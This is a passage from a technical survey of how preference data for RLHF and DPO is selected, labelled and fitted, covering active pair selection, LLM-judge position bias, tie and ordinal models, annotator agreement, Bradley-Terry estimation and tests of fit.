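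The paper's general guarantee applies to a more elaborate algorithm. Apart from constants and logarithms, the leading term in the number of labels it needs is at most 1.2 times a lower bound that holds for any method if gaps never exceed 2, or 7.1 times that bound if they can reach 4. But the algorithm has to collect new labels for every pair it selects in its main rounds, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for pairs chosen in response to earlier labels.

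In tests with real labels from Anthropic's dataset, the greedy rule predicted held-out labels better than five other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then levelled off, while choosing the pairs with predicted outcomes closest to 50–50 started slowly but almost caught up. In a synthetic test, choosing these near-even pairs did worst of all, because the rule used its labels on pairs that differed in the same direction.

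Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, limit the number of rounds. Their method, LRPO-OD, collects pairs until labelling all of them would multiply the determinant of the information matrix by $1+C$. It then selects the most informative ones, buys their labels together and retrains. For $T$ collected pairs and $d$ features, the number of batches is at most

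$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{T S^2}{\lambda d}\right)$$

where $S$ limits the size of the features and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant. With $d=10$, $C=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $S^2/\lambda=1$, this gives about 100 batches. The total reward lost while learning grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. In the worst case, any method with that rate needs a number of labels proportional to $T$, so there is no guarantee that selecting pairs will save labels. It did in the team's experiment, which used synthetic preferences to train a controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart.

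A developer can also choose who labels each pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each labeller a reliability $b$ for each subject, so that the win chance is $\sigma(b\,\theta^\top z)$. The information in a label is then $b^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. If two responses are almost equally good, a labeller with $b=2$ provides four times as much information as one with $b=1$.

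For a gap of 4, however, a labeller with $b=0.6$ provides about 1.6 times as much information as one with $b=1$, because occasional mistakes help reveal the size of the gap. Choosing labellers this way requires knowing $b$, which the main theory assumes but a developer would in practice have to estimate from earlier labels. The paper proves that its choices of pair and labeller are jointly D-optimal in the limit of many labels, and that the resulting policy's shortfall decreases as $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ labels.

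### Sampling and selecting pairs for the policy's objective

A more accurate reward model isn't always the quickest route to a better policy. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the policy generates responses, so that a DPO step points in nearly the same direction as a step that increases the true objective $J$. They define two variations of the current policy:

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\hat r_\theta(x,y)}$$

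The first policy favours responses that training has already made more likely, and the second moves back towards the reference policy. Half the pairs contain one response from each of these two policies, and the other half contain two responses from the current policy.

Like Shi and colleagues' sampler, this mixture makes up for DPO's weak gradient on lopsided pairs. The DPO gradient depends on $\sigma(d^*)-\sigma(\hat d)$, where $d^*$ is the true reward gap and $\hat d$ is the implicit one, while the gradient of $J$ depends on $d^*-\hat d$. The DPO difference is 0.150 when the true gap is 2 and the implicit gap is 1, but only 0.011 when the gaps are 5 and 4. In its exact form, the mixture weights each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\hat d)$, which changes the two values to 0.76 and 0.64.

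The practical version of PILAF replaces the normalising constants with 1 and builds the responses token by token. $\pi^+$ uses $(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ uses $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$, where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores from which the policy and the reference policy compute token probabilities. On average, a pair takes three units of generation instead of two but still needs only one comparison. In the first round, the policy equals the reference policy, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling.

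Feng and colleagues therefore compared the methods in a second round, starting from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B. A Skywork reward model supplied the labels and also scored the results:

| Sampling method | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
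| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent less training. When the team collected new pairs at every training step instead, $J$ was −6.42 with PILAF and −7.11 with ordinary sampling. The rewards were almost equal, so most of that gain came from a lower KL divergence. The comparison method that pairs the policy with the reference also used a modified loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of sampling.

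Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, keep the pool fixed and ask which pair's DPO step would most increase a known utility $q$. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The utility gradient, estimated from the pair, is $q_wg_w+q_lg_l$, and the DPO step is proportional to $\sigma(-\hat d)(g_w-g_l)$. If the two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, the inner product of these vectors is proportional to

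$$\sigma(-\hat d)\,(q_w-q_l)$$

A pair with a utility gap of 0.1 that the policy ranks wrongly ($\hat d=-1$) scores 0.073, while a pair with a gap of 0.3 that it already ranks correctly ($\hat d=2$) scores only 0.036. At the start of training, all implicit gaps are zero, so the rule becomes max-min pairing by utility. The assumption that gradients are at right angles is doubtful for very similar responses, whose gradients can overlap strongly.

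Jin and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 2 7B on personalised writing tasks. They measured utility with ROUGE, which scores word overlap with the user's own text. For news headlines, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.264 with the full rule, 0.251 with the utility gap alone, and 0.196 with pairs chosen by implicit reward. For abstracts, the scores in the same order were 0.448, 0.448 and 0.417. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting pairs by the same measure used in the final test, an advantage the implicit-reward method didn't have. Selecting new pairs after every pass through the data was no better than selecting them once.

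### Comparison with random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their rule first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses are most uncertain (highest entropy), then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. Although the paper calls the method uncertainty-based, the second step selects pairs on which the policy has a clear preference. The team compared the method with random pairs under the same labelling budget, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges.

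Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, model and judge. The table shows six of them, with win rates in per cent and the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks in percentage points. Each figure is a mean over several random seeds.

| Prompts | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
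|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | Skywork | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |

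On harmlessness prompts, Gemma 2B collapsed with random pairs but not with active selection. This is thin evidence that active selection prevents collapse, because the collapse may have occurred in only one run. With random pairs and the Beaver judge, the standard deviation across seeds was 15.9 points, about what one would expect if one of three runs lost 28 points and the others barely changed. On UltraFeedback, active selection had large average losses, including one for Llama 3.2 3B, where random pairs did well.

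Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random pairs. The study covers only one selection rule, two data sources and fairly small models, so it doesn't show that D-optimal or diversity-based rules would fail.

Melikidze and colleagues tested more rules and found large differences between them. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with 30 models, selected one pair per prompt with each rule, and had a language model judge the responses. They then used each rule's dataset to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO gains are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward model gains are measured on RewardBench 2.

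| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Max-min pairing | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. Both this rule and DeltaUCB did far better than random selection, with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs giving better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. Ordinary double Thompson sampling tends to pair two strong responses, which helps a learner find the best response but gives DPO little difference to learn from. InfoMax did worse than random selection for DPO and about as well for the reward model, so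 a pair whose label is informative about rewards may still be a poor pair for DPO.

This may also explain why Shen and colleagues got such good results with D-optimal selection, since they tested only reward models. But it doesn't explain why choosing pairs with large predicted gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. A likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues drew responses from thirty models of very different strength, which offer better chosen responses and wider true gaps than the single policy's own samples that Oh and colleagues used. The studies also estimated gaps differently, and only Oh and colleagues selected prompts as well as pairs. Running both selection rules on both pools would separate these explanations.

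### When selection in rounds pays

Active selection is easiest to justify when training a reward model on expensive human labels. The extra 172 seconds in Oh and colleagues' cycle would cost about 19 cents if a GPU cost $4 an hour, less than many single human labels. With a cheap automatic judge, the same delay can cost more than the labels it saves. For DPO on common tasks, a developer may not need active selection, since always choosing the larger Qwen model's response gave the best average result without any labels. However, this method did badly for reward models, and it requires knowing in advance which model is better at the task.

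A rule can also improve more on random selection when the pool is large and varied, especially if most random pairs are uninformative. With only two similar responses per prompt, it can do little more than choose between prompts. Oh and colleagues suggest that there may be less to gain when the starting policy is strong, though their study didn't isolate the effect of model strength. A reward model that already predicts people's choices well helps, because every rule in the table of four pairs depends on its estimates. Before good estimates are available, a random batch or a one-batch design is a safer start.

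The right number of rounds depends mainly on what has to be retrained. A small reward model on fixed text embeddings takes only minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week, which would allow about ten rounds a week in batches of 250. Retraining a whole language model that often would take much more compute, and Jin and colleagues' results give little reason to select new pairs after every pass. A developer can therefore update the reward model often to choose what people label next, and retrain the policy only when enough new labels have arrived.

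## Collecting the labels and fitting them

After choosing the pairs, the designer decides how to present the two responses, which answers a judge can give and how many judges see each pair. These decisions affect how to estimate the rewards and whether the data can show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

### Left or right

Some judges favour a response because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four language models each judge 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the models had to name a winner, they often chose the same position both times, so the winner depended on the order. GPT-OSS-120b did this in 24 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in up to 53 per cent. People seem to be less affected. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the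 second response almost exactly half the time. All three language models favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 per cent of the time.

A simple model of this bias adds a constant $\delta$ to the reward of the response that comes first. If that response is better by $d$, it wins with probability $\sigma(d+\delta)$. Suppose $d$ and $\delta$ are both 1. If the better response always comes first, it wins 88 per cent of the time, and the estimated gap is 2. If the order is random, it wins 88 per cent of the time in first place and 50 per cent in second, or 69 per cent overall, and the estimated gap is 0.8. Random order stops position from favouring either response, but it makes the estimated gap smaller than the true one.

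A designer who records the order can estimate $\delta$ along with the rewards and recover the true gap, but only if the order varies. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) shows that if one group of responses always comes first against another group and always wins, the estimated position effect is infinite. If the judge is a language model, the designer can also ask for a verdict in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) does.

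### Ties and graded answers

Many pairs are too close to call. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers written with and without access to their personal memories, and rated 18 per cent of the pairs as about the same. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for such answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older extensions that do. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$:

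$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(d-\alpha)-\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The Davidson model of 1970 keeps the ratio of wins to losses at $e^d$, as in Bradley-Terry, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win chances:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

With $\alpha=\ln 3$ and $\nu=1$, equally good responses tie half the time under both models. The table gives the percentage chances that the better response wins, ties or loses.

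| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
| 2 | 71 / 25 / 4 | 53 / 39 / 7 |
| 4 | 95 / 5 / 1 | 78 / 21 / 1 |

Analysts often drop ties or count each one as half a win. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, counts them as half-wins, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2. If judges follow the Davidson model, dropping the ties gives an estimate of 2 and counting them as half-wins gives 1. If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, the estimates are 2.8 and 1.6. Neither method changes which response is ahead, but both can distort the scale of the rewards, which matters for training a policy. With enough ties, a designer can fit both models and keep the one that predicts new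 judgments better. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) generalises both models and reports prediction errors about a hundred times smaller.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also tested how near-ties affect DPO. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence, then used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the clear pairs, with the better translation labelled as the winner, made ordinary DPO produce worse translations, although the policy stayed closer to the reference policy. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula in the loss, a tie pushes the implicit reward gap towards zero, and adding tied pairs no longer made the results worse.

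Judges can also say how much better a response is. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five annotators about each pair, with six possible answers from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other and no option for a tie. An ordinal model, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out in a more general form, places cutpoints $c_j$ between the answers:

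$$P(\text{answer } j)=\sigma(c_{j+1}-d)-\sigma(c_j-d)$$

The Rao-Kupper model is the case with three answers and cutpoints at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Estimating the cutpoints avoids the assumption that "much better" means exactly three times as much as "slightly better". Different groups of annotators may need different cutpoints. In HelpSteer3, one contractor's annotators gave answers that clustered around "better" on either side, while another's gave answers that clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their annotators differently, though the second group also had easier prompts.

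### Ranking several responses at once

An annotator who has read four responses can rank them all with little extra reading. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes the common practice of treating each pair as an independent label. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out that pairs from the same set of three or more are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds nothing. A ranking allows only six of the eight outcomes that three separate labels could produce, because it excludes the two cycles.

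The effect on precision is easy to calculate if all $K$ responses are equally good. After $n$ rankings, the estimated gap between two responses is about $4/K$ times the difference between their average ranks. In a random ranking, the difference between two ranks has variance $K(K+1)/6$. The true variance of the gap is therefore the first expression below, while the formula for independent labels gives the second:

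$$\frac{16}{K^2}\cdot\frac{K(K+1)}{6n}=\frac{8(K+1)}{3Kn}, \qquad \frac{8}{Kn}$$

Treating the pairs from a ranking of $K$ responses as independent labels underestimates the variance by a factor of $(K+1)/3$. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry about as much information as 11 independent labels, and the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.8. The six pairs from a ranking of four carry as much information as 3.6 independent labels.

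*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (2023) shows that the estimates remain sound when rankings are broken into pairs, if annotators choose the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to $e^r$. To get correct standard errors, an analyst can resample whole rankings or use only pairs that have no response in common. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) explains that such pairs are independent under this model, but a ranking of nine responses yields only four of them.

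Incomplete rankings need more care because breaking them into pairs can give wrong estimates no matter how many rankings are collected, according to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017). Suppose three responses have rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, and annotators rank them privately but report only the worst. If the analyst records each of the other two as beating it, the estimated gap between the best and worst responses approaches 2.84 instead of 2.20. If annotators report only the best, the estimate is correct.

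Picking the best response is also easier than ranking them all, and Pukdee and colleagues recommend it for large pools when labels are scarce. A knockout tournament finds the best of 16 responses in four rounds, using 15 comparisons. The paper's upper bound of $\log_2 N$ comparisons for $N$ responses is too low, because $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds.

### How far annotators agree

Published agreement figures vary widely, partly because some dataset builders drop conflicting labels before measuring agreement. The table uses a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The first two figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and the next two from *HelpSteer2* (2024).

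| Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref preferences, all labels | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, all labels | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores, before review | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores, after review | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3 preferences, three most similar labels per pair | 0.89 |

Keeping only the three most similar labels can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three always agree, so the labels that are kept look perfectly reliable. The effect is weaker with six possible answers, but the 0.89 figure is still a poor guide to how often two new annotators would agree.

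Measured agreement also depends on how one counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people who compared research ideas gave the same answer for 44 per cent of pairs, but they preferred opposite ideas in only 10 per cent. In the rest, only one of them saw a tie.

People should agree more when the reward gap is larger, but the recent evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 74 per cent of the pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The standard errors are about 6 and 9 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

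*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports a clearer pattern for HelpSteer3, but the dataset's filter largely guarantees it. When the other annotators agreed on which response was better but on average rated it only slightly better, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96 per cent of the time. When their average preference was stronger, the figure was 100 per cent. The dataset keeps three labels per pair and drops the pair if the labels differ by more than 2 points. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so if two labels in a retained pair average more than 1.5, the third cannot favour the other response.

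Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading examples. Annotators often differed over how long an answer should be (38 per cent of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2) or what an unclear prompt meant (20 and 22 per cent). Errors in the responses contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent. Collecting more labels won't remove these disagreements, and the fitted order then depends on the mix of pairs, through the Borda count. But clearer instructions can help. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), telling annotators to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors raised the rate at which they did not contradict each other from 63 to 75 per cent.

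### Repeating a pair or labelling a new one

A second label on the same pair reduces noise, but a label on a new pair also shows how people judge different content. Suppose a designer wants to estimate something that all the pairs share, such as how much people value brevity. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between pairs and $v$ the noise variance of a single label, which is about 5 for a win chance of 73 per cent. With $N$ pairs and $m$ labels on each, the variance of the estimate is

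$$\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{v}{Nm}$$

For a fixed number of labels, $Nm$, one label per pair is best. If preparing a new pair costs $c$ times as much as a label, the best number of labels per pair is $m=\sqrt{cv/\tau^2}$. With $\tau^2=1$, this gives 0.7 if a pair costs a tenth as much as a label, so one label per pair is still best. If experts write the prompts and each pair costs as much as five labels, the best number is 5.

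Some pairs need labels from several annotators, because one label per pair can't show how much annotators disagree. A designer can collect several labels on a random tenth of the pairs and one on each of the others.

Reducing repeated labels to a majority vote exaggerates reward gaps. If the better response wins 73 per cent of single labels, it wins 82 per cent of votes among three people and 88 per cent among five. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would estimate a reward gap of 1.5 or nearly 2 instead of 1. The vote does reduce the share of wrong labels, from 27 per cent to 18 with three people and 12 with five, which may help some methods. In simulations for *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Bradley-Terry reward models did better than simple classifiers only when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong.

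To keep the scale right, the analyst can train on every label or on the share of annotators who chose each response. Using MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs that most annotators called ties. A reward model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher a 66 per cent chance of winning on average, compared with 58 per cent for a model trained on all the labels.

### Fitting the rewards

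Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times response $i$ beat response $j$, and $n_{ij}=w_{ij}+w_{ji}$. The usual estimate is the set of rewards $u$ that makes the observed labels most likely, which means maximising the log-likelihood $\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$. This is the earlier loss for a mix of pairs with its sign reversed and observed wins in place of expected ones. At the maximum, the expected number of wins for each response equals its actual number, $\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(u_i-u_j)=\sum_j w_{ij}$. Zermelo's method finds this point by writing $\pi_i=e^{u_i}$ and repeatedly replacing $\pi_i$ with

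$$\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

For example, suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, B beats C in 15 of 20, and A beats C in 18 of 20. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Rewards of $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ for A, $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ for B and 0 for C fit all three pairs exactly.

The maximum can also lie at infinity. If A had won all its comparisons, raising its reward would always improve the fit. Ford's condition rules this out. It requires that, however one splits the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, where one must be able to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. The condition is necessary and sufficient for a single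 finite solution, up to a constant added to all the rewards. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it is not enough for the comparison graph to be connected, meaning that some chain of compared pairs links every two responses.

If A, B and C have true rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, about a quarter of datasets with 5 labels per pair violate Ford's condition, nearly always because A never loses or C never wins. With 20 labels per pair, about one dataset in 1,300 violates it. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley-Terry model* (2026) proves that for any connected graph, the chance of a violation goes to zero as the number of labels per pair grows. When the condition fails, the analyst can add a small penalty on large rewards. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, by Butler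 and Whelan, gives a graph-based method for analysing the data without a penalty.

The condition always fails when each pair has only one label and no response appears in more than one pair, which is the case Fisch and colleagues analysed. Reward models can avoid this problem because they use the same parameters to score every response, unless the network is large enough to fit every label. In that case, developers have to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

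### Standard errors and resampling

The information in the labels on one pair is $np(1-p)$, which is 3.75 for A and B, 3.75 for B and C, and 1.8 for A and C. The labels on the two pairs that include B also carry information about the gap between A and C. The variances of the A–B and B–C gaps add, so this information is $1/(1/3.75+1/3.75)=1.875$. Adding the 1.8 from the direct labels gives 3.675, so the standard error of the A–C gap is $1/\sqrt{3.675}=0.52$, compared with 0.75 from the direct labels alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of 2.2 is still wide, at 1.2 to 3.2.

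This calculation assumes that labels are independent. In practice, an annotator who likes long answers likes them in every pair. If an annotator labels 100 pairs and the errors in any two of those labels have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of an average is $1+99\times0.05\approx6$ times as large as it would be with independent labels. In that case, 6,000 labels give an average about as precise as 1,000 independent ones would.

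The bootstrap accounts for this if it resamples whole groups of labels. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, takes all the labels for each one, refits the rewards, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The spread of the estimates gives the standard error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* used 5,000 such resamples of prompts for its agreement figures.

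To account for variation among annotators as well as prompts, the analyst resamples each separately, with replacement. Each label's weight is the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its annotator was drawn. This method requires a record of who gave each label and works poorly with fewer than about 20 annotators. Some resamples may also violate Ford's condition, so it is worth reporting how many do.

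### When the model doesn't fit

Now suppose that A beats C only 12 times out of 20, and the other results stay the same. The direct labels put the gap between A and C at $\ln(12/8)=0.41$, while the route through B still puts it at 2.20. No set of rewards fits all three pairs, and the estimate depends on which pairs the designer chose:

| Labels | Estimated gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only, 20 each | 2.20 |
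| A–C only, 20 | 0.41 |
| All three pairs, 20 each | 0.99 |
| 200 on A–C and 20 on each of the others | 0.49 |
| 20 on A–C and 200 on each of the others | 1.92 |

The last two rows assume the same win rates. The model-based standard error for the third row is 0.40, which does not reflect that a different design could have produced 2.20.

A test of fit compares the wins with those the model expects. For 20 labels on each pair, the fitted win chances are 62, 62 and 73 per cent, compared with 75, 75 and 60 per cent in the data. If $\hat w_{ij}$ is the expected number of wins, the misfit statistic is

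$$G^2=2\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\ln\frac{w_{ij}}{\hat w_{ij}}\approx4.5$$

If the model is correct, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. With $p$ compared pairs and $n$ responses, the distribution has $p-(n-1)$ degrees of freedom, which here is $3-2=1$. A value of 4.5 or more would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

If the designer had compared only A with B and B with C, there would be no degrees of freedom left, so the model would fit perfectly whatever the annotators said. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove this for a related model of numerical comparisons. Their misfit statistic is always zero when the comparison graph is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops.

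Most preference datasets have almost no loops. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* checked its training comparisons and found a loop of three or more responses in none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts and only one of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts. The labels within a prompt therefore can't be used to test whether Bradley-Terry holds.

An analyst can add up the misfit statistics from many triangles. With one triangle for each of 50 prompts and 10 labels on each side, this takes 1,500 labels. If the model is correct, the sum of the statistics should be about 50, give or take 10. If every triangle had the win rates in the example, the sum would be about 160.

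### Cycles and other misfit

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around a loop sum to zero, so the product of the win chances is the same in both directions. In the first version of the example, the products are $0.75\times0.75\times0.1$ and $0.25\times0.25\times0.9$, both 0.056. In the second, they are 0.225 and 0.0375. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) uses the equality under the model to generate reference data for a test by shuffling outcomes in ways that make no difference if the model holds.

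An older test by Kendall and Smith counts the triples of items whose majority preferences form a cycle. It finds none in the example, because most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The test can also miss real cycles. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added two circular patterns. The older test detected them 8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Singh and Davidov's own statistic, which adds up the squared misfit over all pairs, detected them 82 per cent of the time.

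Their statistic also loses power if most pairs have few comparisons. In a simulation where the misfit lay among the most heavily compared pairs, the statistic detected it 11 per cent of the time when calculated from every pair, but 68 per cent when calculated only from pairs with at least ten comparisons.

### How few labels can change the order

A good fit doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of labels whose removal would change the top-ranked model in several public datasets:

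| Dataset | Judge | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |

Trying every subset would take far too long, so they estimate the influence of each label. If $H$ is the information matrix of all the labels together, removing a label with outcome $a$, predicted win chance $p$ and feature difference $z$ changes the estimated parameters by about

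$$-(a-p)\,H^{-1}z$$

The method removes the labels that most favour the current order, then refits the model to check that the order changes. It can miss smaller subsets that would also change the order, so the true minimum may be lower than the figures in the table.

In Chatbot Arena, the two labels were losses by one of the top two models (both versions of GPT-4) to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because the fitted model gave them a very low probability. The result also depends on how close the top two models were, so it is little evidence about the rest of the ranking. Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of MT-bench to its expert annotators and carefully written questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may be further apart.

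In the three-response example with the poor fit, A leads B by 0.49. Removing 8 of the 60 labels, all wins for A over B, puts B first. Those 8 labels are a large share of the data, but A's lead has a standard error of 0.38, so the order is uncertain even with all 60 labels.

An analyst can reduce the influence of upsets, in which the worse response wins, by allowing for careless answers. In the ordinary model, a loss to a response scored 4 lower has a weight of 0.98 in adjusting the estimated gap. If the model assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, the weight falls to 0.24.

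## Testing one design against another

The direct way to compare two designs is to build a dataset with each, train a model on each dataset and compare the models. This isolates the effect of the design only if everything else is the same. When Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs, for example, they used the same prompts and starting model for both. Each run trained for 625 steps of 64 pairs and used each pair four times, so it required 10,000 labelled pairs.

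| What differs between the designs | What may explain the result instead |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Easier or more varied prompts |
| Starting model | An earlier round of training |
| Number of labelled pairs | More data |
| Training steps | Longer training |
| Source of the labels | More accurate labels |
| Responses generated or scored per prompt | More computation |
| Effort spent on tuning | A better learning rate or $\beta$ |

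If one design produces twice as many pairs as another, a developer can match either the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data, but not both. Designs with equal numbers of labels can also differ greatly in how many responses they require. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a pool of 400 responses took 80 times as much generation as a pool of five, and both supplied one pair per prompt. This comparison is fair if human labels are the main expense. If a reward model supplies the labels, the developer should also test five responses to each of many more prompts, using the same total compute.

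Using the same $\beta$ for every design can also bias the comparison. By the density-ratio formula for max-min pairing, a larger pool has the same effect on the optimum as a smaller $\beta$, so a value tuned for five candidates may be too low for 400. It is fairer to try the same few values of $\beta$ for each design and choose among them on separate prompts.

### The noise in a win rate

A model that wins on 48 per cent of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of

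$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.52}{805}}\approx 1.8\text{ percentage points}$$

This formula treats each prompt as a win or a loss, but AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability of preferring the model, which can only make the error smaller. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends calculating the error from the scores themselves.

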